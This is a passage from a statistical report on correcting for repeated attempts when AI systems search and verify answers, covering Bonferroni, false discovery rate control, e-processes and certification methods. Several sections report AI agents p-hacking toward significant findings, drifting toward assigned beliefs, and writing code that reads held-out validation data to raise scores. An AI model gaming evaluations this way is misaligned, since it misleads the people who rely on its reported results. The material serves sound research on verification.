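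The real projects support this account only indirectly, because none of them varied only the length of the search. Aletheia, Bolzano and the systems in FrontierMath Erdős used different models on different problems. In the second batch of First Proof, three systems built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro worked on the same problems at very different costs, but their prompts and methods of checking also differed. Adamczewski and Bloom repeated attempts on the same conjectures with larger budgets, but they also changed the agent's configuration, and Lean would have rejected any false proofs. These projects show how many false proofs can pass a fallible check when few problems are solvable, but not how many more would pass if the same system searched for twice as long.

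## Corrections that count the attempts

If 100 independent attempts are all wrong, a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers will almost certainly accept at least one. The traditional remedy is to make each check stricter as the number of attempts grows. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires a known false acceptance rate for each candidate and a full record of the attempts, and developers often have neither.

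### Dividing the error among the attempts

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the total error a researcher will tolerate by the number of tests. With 20 vitamins and a 5% limit, each vitamin needs a p-value of 0.25% or less. This works even if the tests aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and 20 × 0.25% = 5%.

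The correction is easiest to apply when software generates the tests and can count them. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a detector for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a language model's text. The detector tests many stretches of a document and multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of stretches tested. This keeps the chance of a false accusation below the set limit, however long the document is.

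How much the correction matters depends on the number of tests. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applies it to rules for when a model should answer, with an error limit for each group of questions. With five groups, dropping the correction did no visible harm and let the model answer 58% of questions instead of 48%. With 57 subjects, dropping it raised the rate at which error limits were exceeded from 0.6% to 14.0%, although the model was answering fewer than 2% of the questions.

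Now suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a question it can't solve, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance that any wrong answer is accepted. The verifier may then accept each wrong answer with a probability of at most 0.05%, or one in 2,000. To show with 95% confidence that the verifier meets this limit, the developer would have to test it on about 6,000 wrong answers and see no false acceptances. A verifier with a rate of exactly 0.05% would reject n wrong answers in a row with probability 0.9995ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 6,000. If the verifier accepted one wrong answer, the developer would need to test about 9,500. Since stronger models make subtler errors, the wrong answers should come from the model that will do the searching.

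Combining weaker checks looks like an easier route. Suppose an answer must pass every check, and each check accepts 20% of wrong answers.

| Checks | Combined false acceptance rate | Chance that a wrong answer passes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | Almost 100% |
| Three, independent | 0.8% | 55% |
| Five, independent | 0.03% | 3% |
| Five, all fooled by the same 1% of wrong answers | 1.03% | 65% |

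Five independent checks would be enough, but if each rejects 5% of right answers, only 77% of right answers will pass all five. If a shared flaw makes all five accept the same 1% of wrong answers, the combined verifier is too lenient, and testing the checks one at a time won't reveal this. Combining checks therefore makes a strict verifier easier to build, but certifying it still requires running all five on the same wrong answers, and as many of them as a single verifier would need. Ruling out a joint acceptance rate of 1% takes about 300 wrong answers with no joint acceptance, and showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000.

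For language-model judges, 1% is optimistic, given how often Iyengar's eight judges accepted the same wrong answers. If the flaw instead affects every wrong answer on 1% of the questions and none on the rest, the chance of a false claim over 100 attempts is much lower, about 4%.

### Limiting the share of false claims

Someone who runs a model on thousands of problems may accept a few errors among hundreds of solutions. Bonferroni is too strict for this because it limits the chance of even one error. The **Benjamini–Hochberg procedure**, from 1995, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported results that are wrong. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest of M values with 5%/M, the next with 2 × 5%/M, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and reports that result and all those with smaller p-values.

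Here are the five smallest of ten p-values. The other five are all above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni (limit 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Report | Report |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Report | Report |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | Report | Don't report |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Report | Don't report |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | Don't report | Don't report |

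The third-ranked p-value misses its own limit, but the procedure still reports that result because the fourth-ranked p-value meets its limit. The reasoning is that if all ten hypotheses were null, about 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 of their p-values would fall below 0.02 by chance. Four results below 0.02 therefore include about 0.2 false ones, or 5% of the four.

To use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on a model's answers, a developer needs a p-value for each answer, meaning the chance that a wrong answer would score at least as high. Bolzano's search of about 3,800 open problems produced about 214 apparent solutions. If all of them passed, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% would set a cutoff that lets through about 0.3% of wrong answers. Bonferroni's cutoff would let through 0.0013%, and Bolzano's own screening let through about 7%. Benjamini–Hochberg adapts to the base rate without anyone having to know it,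 because the cutoff gets stricter when few answers score well.

Benjamini–Hochberg requires all the p-values up front, so it doesn't suit a system that tests one idea after another. **Online false discovery rate control** allows a decision on each test as soon as its p-value is available. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a system built around one such method, LORD, in which each test uses up some of the permitted error and each discovery restores some.

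With a 5% target and a starting budget of 0.5%, LORD sets the limit for test t as

0.5% × γ(t) + 4.5% × (the sum of γ(t − s) over all earlier discoveries, where s is the number of the test that made the discovery).

The weights γ add up to at most 1 and shrink with time, starting with 0.0535 and 0.0116. Sargsyan illustrates the method with five proposed improvements to a classifier.

| Test | p-value | Limit | Discovery? |
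|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The discovery on the first test raised the limit for the second ninefold, to about 0.25% (0.5% × 0.0116 + 4.5% × 0.0535). The second result would have been significant at the usual 5% level, but its p-value was far above this limit.

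Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of which were real effects. A fixed 5% threshold found 64% of the real effects, but 41% of its discoveries were false. LORD cut the false share to 1.1% but found only 29% of the real effects. Compared with the fixed threshold, it missed about 70 more real effects and made about 90 fewer false discoveries.

LORD's rewards don't help with repeated attempts at one question, because the search ends at the first acceptance. LORD can still spread the error over a search with no fixed length. If the whole 5% went into the starting budget, the first attempt would have a limit of 0.27% and the hundredth about 0.002%, compared with 0.05% for each of 100 attempts under Bonferroni.

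### What counts as one attempt

The Bonferroni correction remains valid when attempts resemble each other, but it becomes stricter than necessary. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this point about its own 21 comparisons, which all apply one training method to related models. In the extreme case, if 100 samples give the same wrong answer and the verifier always gives that answer the same verdict, the search has effectively made one attempt.

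One measure of the overlap is the **effective number of attempts**, the number of independent attempts that would give the same chance of a false claim. In the earlier clinical-trial table, ten looks at one growing dataset gave a 19% chance of a false positive, the same as about four independent tests. A hundred looks were equivalent to about nine. The effective number also depends on the threshold. At the 1.07% threshold McPherson calculated for ten looks, the ten looks are equivalent to nearly five independent tests.

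A developer can estimate the effective number of independent attempts for a language model by running the whole search on questions the model can't solve. Suppose a single attempt ends in a false acceptance 5% of the time and a search of up to 20 attempts does so 30% of the time. The effective number is then about seven. But the developer has now measured the false acceptance rate of the whole search, so they no longer need a correction based on the number of attempts.

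There is no agreed way to count attempts within a single chain of thought. The chain on the raspberry question contained two counts of the letters, which could be called two attempts or one attempt with a correction. A longer chain might contain ten uses of "Wait", 40 intermediate results and 400 sentences. The Bonferroni limit would be 0.5%, 0.125% or 0.0125% depending on which of these counts as an attempt, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over the others. The steps also build on each other, so they are far from independent.

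Researchers also have to choose which tests to group together. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of how models write analytics code, corrects for 252 main comparisons as one family and treats its other questions as separate families. This grouping is reasonable, but a different one would have given different limits.

Even a log of every test that was run can omit hypotheses that the correction should cover. Goeman and Solari point out that when a researcher chooses hypotheses after looking at the data, these include every hypothesis the researcher would have chosen if the data had been different. An agent that picks three subgroups out of dozens because they look promising may record only three tests.

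### A final check that the search never used

Selective inference discards the evidence used to choose a hypothesis, so it doesn't need to count the attempts. In the earlier example of **conditioning**, the researcher looked only at hypotheses with p-values below 0.10. Passing that cutoff therefore no longer counted as evidence, and a p-value of 0.04 became 0.40. If there is no real effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 40% of those below 0.10 are also below 0.04.

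The standard is just as strict when researchers select results first. Of 100 useless vitamins, about ten will have p-values below 0.10. If the researcher conditions on that cutoff and then applies Bonferroni to those ten, a vitamin needs an original p-value of 0.0005, the same threshold as correcting for all 100. Goeman and Solari prove that for every method that selects and then conditions, a method defined on the full collection reports at least as many findings with the same error limit. They conclude that researchers can often gain power by working with the full collection. That is hard when nobody can list what a model might have tried.

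**Data splitting** is a simple form of conditioning. The researcher explores one half of the data freely, chooses a hypothesis, and tests it on the other half. The number of hypotheses tried on the first half doesn't matter. The drawback is that the final test uses only half the data.

For a language model, the counterpart is a final verifier that played no part in the search. The system can make any number of attempts and use any checks along the way, but it submits only one answer. If the final verifier accepts 5% of wrong submissions, at most 5% of unsolvable questions end in a false claim, however many attempts the search made. About 60 wrong submissions with no false acceptance are enough to show that this rate is at most 5%, compared with 6,000 for the Bonferroni limit. These submissions must be answers that survived the search, because those are the hardest errors to catch. Low base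 rates remain a problem, as they were with open mathematics problems.

The final verifier stops being independent once its verdicts influence the search. If a rejection sends the system back for another answer, the verifier becomes one more check inside the search, and after 20 submissions the chance of a false claim is back to 64%. A developer who adjusts the system until more answers pass gradually causes the same problem. A verifier can also lack independence from the start if it misses the same errors as the searching model.

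In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much false positives increase when a model uses the same evidence to search for an analysis and to confirm its result. They gave eleven language models simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Over ten rounds, each model could change its analysis after seeing the estimated effect. The models reported a significant effect in 11.1% of experiments, compared with 7.5% for the analyses they chose before seeing any results.

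He and colleagues then split each experiment into batches and fixed the analysis of every batch before revealing its outcomes, which could guide only the analysis of later batches. False positives fell to 6.8%, about the same as with no search, and every observation still counted as evidence. A developer could apply the same rule to programs by using a fresh set of hidden tests in each round, but a single mathematics question isn't divided into batches.

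In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find general patterns in other models' behaviour, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the agents relied on their own judgement, roughly 40% to 95% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method. The researchers reserved half of the queries to test the proposed patterns on fresh evidence and applied a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows any dependence between tests. This brought the false share close to the 10% target, but the agents found 36% fewer real patterns.

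The variant also needed a maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and setting it too high made every test stricter. Madras and colleagues designed a method that uses the number actually tested. To make this valid, they restrict how much the agent can learn from the results before it decides what to test next.

### Agents that analyse data

Statistical theory applies most directly to AI agents that analyse datasets, because their output includes p-values. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Some agents tried to correct for multiple testing, but this didn't fix the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after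 seeing the data.

An agent can search selectively even when nobody asks it for a striking result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and didn't tell any agent to reach a particular conclusion. Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and reported one of the 100. With 20 agents for each belief on each question, this produced 160 reports.

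On immigration, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. The agents' results were nearly identical in the first round and moved apart as each group explored different analyses. The final choice widened the gap. Shuffling the immigration figures to remove any real connection with attitudes only partly closed it.

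A different model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the reports and found no major methodological error in 86% of them. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics passed 78% of a sample of 40 by majority vote. These reviewers were independent of the search, but they saw only the analysis the agent selected. Each analysis was defensible by itself, so the review couldn't detect how the agent had selected it and can't replace a test on independent data.

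Miao and colleagues suggest comparing a reported result with the other analyses that someone could have run. Their m-value is twice the share of acceptable analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. They built a reference set of 4,392 analyses of the immigration data for about $100. In this set, 40% of the statistically significant results that human teams had reported were in the most extreme 5%, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own significant results.

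The m-value shows whether a result is unusual, not whether it is false. Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value also depends on which beliefs the researchers give the agents, since adding agents with extreme views makes extreme results look ordinary. They also report that the latest models seem harder to steer this way, so the 72% figure may not apply to current systems.

Their own correction takes advantage of the fact that researchers can rerun an agent. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They then start the agent afresh on some samples where that analysis looks at least as good as it originally did and on some where it looks worse, and record how often it picks the same analysis. Suppose it reported a p-value of 0.02 and picks the same analysis in 60% of the favourable samples and 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is

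(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 0.058,

which is no longer significant. If the agent picked the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value would stay at 0.02.

This correction uses conditioning but doesn't need a list of attempts, only how often the agent makes the same choice. In simulations, it brought the false positive rate close to 5%. On real data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. On data about the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. If the request is vague, the agent may rarely repeat an analysis, which makes the frequencies hard to estimate. The correction also doesn't account for a person rewriting the prompt after seeing the results, and it can't be applied to a single mathematics question,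 which has no dataset to resample.

### Putting the rules in code

In Sargsyan's system, a program rather than the agent computes each LORD limit from the previous results and decides whether the new result passes. The agent therefore can't test a hypothesis without using up part of the error budget. Another part of the program chooses the statistical test and gives every hypothesis its own unused share of the data. With 50 hypotheses, each one gets about a fiftieth of the validation data, which makes small effects hard to find.

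Counting the attempts correctly doesn't help if the p-values are wrong. On a small wine dataset, an earlier version of the system used a test that treated 30 overlapping splits of the data as independent. Three of the five proposed improvements had p-values below 0.0001 and passed LORD's limits. A valid test on separate data gave p-values between 0.125 and 1, so none passed. Agents also choose invalid tests themselves. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces 425 hypothesis-testing tasks for agents, GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in a dataset but still used ordinary linear regression and reported a false discovery.

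The model's code also has to be kept from accessing the held-out data. Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the validation file was and instructed it to write code that maximized its validation score and loaded any validation data it could find. Every working program it wrote read the file. When Sargsyan ran the programs in an environment without the file, none could read it. With ordinary instructions, none of the model's programs tried to read the file. The main system doesn't use this isolated environment yet.

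### Committing before the model exists

Scientists often guard against selective analysis by **preregistration**, publishing the plan before collecting the data. Preregistration is difficult when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling documents, because a researcher can secretly try out prompts on the model first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that the researcher settle the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, register them with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards.

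They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or favoured the second day at least 53% of the time. On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diets. In a test they had preregistered themselves, six of seven failed.

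These failure rates of about 73% are hard to interpret without a base rate. In the diet task, 27% of the hacks crossed the 53% line again on the next model, compared with about 24% of all valid combinations. Choosing a combination because it had worked on the old model therefore gave almost no advantage, which is what preregistration should achieve. In the review task, 26% of the hacks carried over, compared with a base rate of about 12%, so some of the bias transferred.

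The median wait for an eligible model would have been about ten days. Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations.

### Attempts that nobody reports

All of these methods depend on a complete record of the attempts. Suppose a log shows five attempts, so readers apply a limit of 1% to each, but there were actually 100. The chance that a wrong answer passed is then up to 63% instead of 5%. The developer may have left out the other attempts without intending to deceive anyone, because they were crashed runs, abandoned prompts or a colleague's work.

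Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that the missing evidence is the analyses that would have refuted a claim but that nobody ran or published. Using the same survey data, they told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression and another to find none. The first reported a p-value of 0.0006 and the second 0.855. The two results conflict less than the p-values suggest, since the second agent's confidence interval includes the first agent's estimate. But a reader who saw only one report could not know about the other. Fa and Culjak propose that agents also try to refute each claim before publication. This helps only if researchers also publish the failed attempts to defend the claim.

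Preregistration can also hide attempts, because a researcher could register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that one registry blocks near-duplicate plans and another eventually makes every plan public.

The objection is right that no formula can correct for attempts it doesn't include, but some records are much easier to keep than others. A Bonferroni correction requires a count of every attempt in the search. Rerunning an agent requires only its original prompt and settings, and a final verifier requires only a count of how often the developer has used it. An outside organization can keep that count by holding the verifier and logging each submission. For the second batch, First Proof's organizers went further and ran the systems themselves. Unreported failures don't matter for a proof that Lean has checked.

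## Corrections that allow stopping at any time

Some corrections divide the permitted error among attempts, but nobody can say how many attempts a single chain of thought contains. Another family of tests doesn't need that number. These tests measure evidence as a gambler's winnings from bets against the hypothesis being tested, so they stay valid however often someone checks the evidence and whatever their reason for stopping.

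### A bet against the null hypothesis

Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that a coin lands heads at most half the time. She starts with $1 and, before every flip, stakes half her money on heads at even odds. Heads multiplies her money by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. If the claim is true, she can't expect to gain, since on average a fair coin leaves her money unchanged and a coin that favours tails reduces it. If she turns $1 into $20 anyway, either she has been very lucky or the claim is false.

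Suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has $20. No flip has a positive expected gain, so this plan can't raise her expected final wealth above $1. If she reaches $20 with probability p, those cases alone contribute at least 20p dollars to the average, so p is at most 1/20. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. **Ville's inequality** states that, if the null hypothesis is true,

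P(the winnings ever reach 1/α) ≤ α.

The bound allows optional stopping because it limits the chance of ever reaching $20. The gambler can check her winnings after every flip for as long as she likes, and that chance is still at most 5%. She doesn't need to count her checks, because the bound covers all of them together. In the earlier clinical-trial table, by contrast, a researcher who kept testing at the 5% level without limit was certain to get a false positive eventually.

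In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022), Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues call a running measure of evidence an **e-process** if its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, whatever the stopping rule. The gambler can change the size of her bet each round, as long as she sets it before seeing the outcome. She should never bet all her money, because if she lost, she would have nothing left to bet and her wealth could not reflect later evidence.

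If both hypotheses give exact probabilities for the data, the winnings grow fastest when each bet pays the likelihood ratio. The calibrated reasoner that doubled or halved its odds after each check was therefore already using an e-process. Ville's inequality gives the same 1-in-32 limit on the chance of accepting a wrong answer, without a prior.

The inequality doesn't help a reasoner that misjudges its evidence. Each of the worthless checks described earlier multiplied the supposed evidence for a wrong answer by 1.25 on average, so the inequality didn't apply.

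Procedures that allow stopping at any time lose some power. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that at a sample size fixed in advance, they can't be more powerful than the best test designed for that size, and in practice they are less powerful. For example, nine heads in ten flips has a p-value of 1.1% in an ordinary test planned for ten flips, but the gambler would have $19.22, just short of her target.

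The guarantee doesn't cover starting again, either. If the gambler plays 20 independent games and reports only the best, her chance of showing $20 can be as high as 64%. She could instead report the average of the 20 games, which is a valid measure of evidence. But if the other 19 games end with almost nothing, the best one must reach about $400 to bring the average up to $20. This matches the Bonferroni limit, since 5% divided by 20 is 1/400. The amount her best game must reach therefore rises with each restart, but not with the number of times she looks.

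### Certifying the most frequent answer

Majority voting suits this kind of test, because the software can draw samples one at a time and stop once the result is clear. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, test whether an answer chosen in advance is the one the model gives most often. Against each rival answer, the winnings are

(1 + λ)ᵃ(1 − λ)ᵇ,

where a is the number of votes for the chosen answer, b is the number for the rival, and λ is a stake between 0 and 1. Votes for any other answer leave the winnings unchanged. If the model gives the rival at least as often as the chosen answer, no vote has a positive expected gain.

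With a stake of 0.5 and votes of 12 to 2, the winnings are 1.5¹² × 0.5², or about 32. That would pass the threshold of 20 for a single test at 5%, but CITE uses a threshold of 60, so sampling continues. At 14 to 2, the winnings reach about 73, which passes the threshold. The best stake for a 12 to 2 split is about 0.71, which gives 53, but this can't be known before the votes are in. CITE therefore divides the starting money among several stakes in advance and adds up their winnings.

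The bar is 60 because CITE splits the 5% equally among three possible failures. One is that the chosen answer beats a rival by luck. CITE also has to rule out a more popular rival that hasn't appeared yet, which is a real risk when a model gives hundreds of different answers to one question. To do this, it calculates a lower bound on the probability of the chosen answer and an upper bound on the probability of any answer it hasn't seen, and certifies the chosen answer only if the lower bound is above the upper one. The other two possible failures are that the lower bound is wrong and that the upper bound is wrong.

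An answer with probability u is missing from t independent samples with probability (1 − u)ᵗ. At most 1/u answers can have a probability of at least u, so the chance that any of them is missing is at most (1 − u)ᵗ/u. CITE's upper bound on the probability of an unseen answer is the smallest u for which this is no more than 1/60. The bound is 31% after 14 samples and about 7% after 100.

Ota and colleagues tested CITE on competition mathematics, science problems and emergency-room cases. On the emergency-room cases, Qwen3-30B's answers were so consistent that CITE certified at least 98% of them after about 12 samples on average. A Bonferroni method with a fixed number of samples never certified more than about 11%. They also tried to certify the second most frequent answer, which should fail. CITE and the comparison methods certified that answer at most 1.2% of the time in every combination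 of model and dataset but one, where the highest rate was 5.2%, within sampling error of the 5% limit.

CITE's guarantee requires the target answer to be chosen without using the votes, so it doesn't cover a developer who sees which answer is ahead and then certifies it. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) avoids this problem by starting a separate bet on each answer when it first appears. The first answer gets 1/2 of the permitted error, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and the jth 1/(j(j + 1)), so the total never exceeds the permitted error, however many answers appear. With a permitted error of 10%, the bars for the first three answers are 20, 60 and 120.

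Their method certifies an answer only if the model gives it more than half the time. With a bar of 20, certification takes roughly eight samples for an answer the model gives 90% of the time and about 150 for one it gives 60% of the time. A reward model helps set the size of the bets. If its scores are poor, certification takes longer, but the guarantee still holds.

### When the most frequent answer is wrong

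Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and any of many other answers the remaining 30% of the time.

| Votes | Wrong answer ahead of the right one | Right answer ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 58% | 28% | 14% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 2% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |

When the model's most frequent answer is wrong, more sampling makes the vote more decisive and more likely to be wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) both prove that the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If the wrong answer were CITE's target, CITE would need roughly 600 votes to separate it from the right one and would then certify it. This would not count as an error, because the model does give that answer most often.

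Singh and Chowdhury's method would almost certainly certify neither answer, since neither has a majority. But if the model gave the wrong answer 90% of the time, the method would certify it after about eight samples. They acknowledge that a "confidently mistaken" model quickly gets a certificate for a wrong answer.

In their experiments, when Qwen2.5-3B could draw up to 24 samples for each MATH-500 problem, 99.2% of the certified answers were right. With up to 512 samples, this fell to 94.5%. Failures of the statistical guarantee don't seem to explain the drop. At a permitted error of 10%, every certified answer had a majority when the researchers checked it against all 512 samples. Longer sampling probably led to certified answers on more questions where the model was less consistent and more often wrong. Late passes in the earlier retry example were worse for a similar reason.

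The certificate was still a useful guide to when the model should answer. With up to 512 samples, the method certified answers to 65.2% of the problems. Overall accuracy was 78.0%, which implies that only about 47% of the uncertified answers were right. Withholding all the uncertified answers would have reduced the false-claim rate from 22% to under 4%, but would also have lost about 16 right answers per 100 problems.

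Sometimes the right answer is among the samples but loses the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 responses per question from three models, and the majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 responses 43% of the time. A good verifier could have picked it out, but counting more votes might only have confirmed the wrong answer. In the other 57%, even a perfect verifier could not have helped, because none of the responses was right.

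Bayesian stopping rules for votes have the same limit. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) proposes to stop sampling when the posterior probability that the leading answer is the model's most frequent one reaches a target. The prior, estimated from earlier questions, describes how concentrated the model's answers tend to be. If there are only two possible answers and the model gives one of them two-thirds of the time, a 95% target requires a lead of five votes.

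The prior can save many samples. In a simulation with a favourite at 50% and a runner-up at 20%, the method needed an average of 12.4 samples to reach a 95% target and picked the true favourite 96.4% of the time. A standard rule without this prior needed 24.6 samples and picked it 99.5% of the time, more often than the target required. But the saving depends on a good prior, and Huang and colleagues leave open how well their guarantees hold when the estimated prior is biased.

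On a test of common-sense questions, with a 99% target and an estimated prior, the method found GPT-4o mini's most frequent answer 99.6% of the time after about five samples, but only 85.8% of the answers it returned were correct. A system that presented the 99% target as confidence that the answer was correct would be overconfident by about 13 percentage points.

### Watching one chain of thought

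Votes come from separate samples, but a model can also settle on an answer within one chain of thought. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses e-processes to decide when to end the chain. Its software, CES, splits the text at blank lines and makes the model give an answer at each break. It then measures stability, the number of consecutive breaks with the same answer, capped at eight and divided by eight. If the latest answers are 2, 3, 3 and 3, stability is 3/8.

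CES runs two bets on a smoothed version of this signal. The commit bet gains when stability is above its slow-moving average and loses when it is below. Its null hypothesis is that, given everything so far, stability isn't expected to exceed that average at the next break. The abstain bet gains when stability falls and loses when it rises, and its null hypothesis is that stability has no tendency to fall.

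If the commit bet's winnings reach 1/α first, CES returns the current answer. If the abstain bet's winnings reach it first, CES passes the question to a fallback. If neither does, the model finishes its reasoning and gives its final answer. With α at 10%, the winnings must reach 10. If stability stays 0.4 above its average and the stake is at its maximum of one half, each break multiplies the winnings by 1.2, so CES commits after 13 breaks.

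Lee and colleagues tested CES on 12 combinations of three reasoning models and four sets of mathematics problems. They compared it with Conformal Thinking, which sets its stopping threshold using 50 labelled questions. The figures below are average accuracies when both methods could stop early either to commit to an answer or to abstain. The token counts include the tokens used for the extra answers.

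| Share of the full token count allowed | CES | Conformal Thinking, same stability signal | Conformal Thinking, best signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 44.1% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| Up to 50% | 57.4% | 41.5% | 44.1% |
| Up to 80% | 67.7% | 41.5% | 56.2% |

Running every chain to the end gave 72.6%, so halving the tokens lowered the score by about 15 percentage points. When the methods could stop early only to commit, CES's advantage at half the tokens was much smaller (56.7% against 54.5%).

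These results show that stability is a useful signal for saving computation. But α does not limit wrong answers, and Lee and colleagues say that their guarantee covers the signal, not whether the answer is correct. When a model keeps restating a wrong guess, as gpt-oss-20b did with 2005, its answer becomes more stable each time, which helps the commit bet.

The null hypothesis is also likely to be false whenever a model settles on an answer, right or wrong, because stability then rises above its slow average. Lee and colleagues give a weaker bound for this case, in which α is multiplied by the average winnings at the end of the chain. For the commit bet, they measured averages between 158 and 1,118. With α at 10%, the bound on the probability of an early commit is therefore at least 15.8, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5% would require an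 α between about 0.004% and 0.03%, depending on the model and dataset.

The researchers also counted harmful commits, in which CES stopped on a wrong answer although the full chain would have reached the right one. These occurred on 26% of all questions with α at 10%, and on 13% with α at 1%. Both figures exclude questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. A smaller α reduces harmful commits, but a developer who needs a particular error rate has to measure it on labelled questions, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

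### Learning what failure looks like

A bet can be about correctness if we first learn how the signal behaves in right and wrong runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents and step-by-step reasoners. A verifier scores the run after every step. Using past runs that people or an answer key have labelled as successes or failures, E-valuator estimates how many times more likely a sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. It stops the run when this ratio gets high enough.

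The software gets the ratio from an ordinary classifier. Suppose 60% of past runs succeeded, so before any scores the odds of failure are 2 to 3. After three steps, the classifier puts the probability of failure at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The scores have multiplied the odds by 13.5, which is the likelihood ratio. The ratio is an e-process if it is exact and the null hypothesis is that the run will succeed. In that case, stopping runs when the ratio reaches 20 would stop at most 5% of successful runs.

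A learned ratio is only approximate, so E-valuator sets its threshold from data rather than from Ville's inequality. When Sadhuka and colleagues tried a variant of the inequality with the learned ratios, it stopped too many successful runs on two of the three datasets they discuss in most detail. E-valuator takes labelled successful runs that it didn't use to learn the ratio, records the highest ratio each one reached, and sets the threshold near the top of those values. Because each value is the maximum over a whole run, the threshold still allows a check after every step. For a 5% limit that holds with 95% confidence, E-valuator needs at least 59 such runs.

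E-valuator limits how often it stops a run that would have succeeded, but not how often it lets a failed run through, which is the error that produces false claims. With that limit set at 40%, it stopped 31% of the successful runs and 78% of the failed ones on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Applying the same nominal limit to the verifier's raw scores stopped 84% of the failed runs but also 60% of the successful ones.

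At those rates, the share of surviving answers that are wrong depends on how many runs would succeed. If 60 of 100 runs would succeed, about 41 successes and 9 failures survive, so 18% of the remaining answers are wrong. If only 10 would succeed, about 7 successes and 20 failures survive, so 74% are wrong.

Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is then that the run will fail, and the system accepts an answer only when the scores are much more typical of success than of failure. With a 5% limit, the system would accept at most about 5% of failing runs, however often it checked them. Neither CITE nor CES directly limits the false acceptance rate in this way. The limit applies to each run separately, so a system that restarts until it accepts a run still needs a correction for the restarts. The limit also depends on new runs resembling the labelled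 ones, and harder questions or a different model could change how the verifier scores failures.

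## Corrections that calibrate the stopping rule on labelled questions

A developer can measure how often a search ends in a wrong answer by running the whole search on questions with known answers. As with the effective number of attempts, this makes a correction for each attempt unnecessary, because the measurement covers the whole search. But the developer must still use the results to choose a stopping threshold, and a threshold can perform well on those questions by chance.

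### Five thresholds and 500 questions

Suppose a system thinks until its confidence reaches a threshold and then answers. If it reaches its token limit first, it abstains. The developer wants a false-claim rate of at most 10% and tries five thresholds on 500 labelled questions.

| Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
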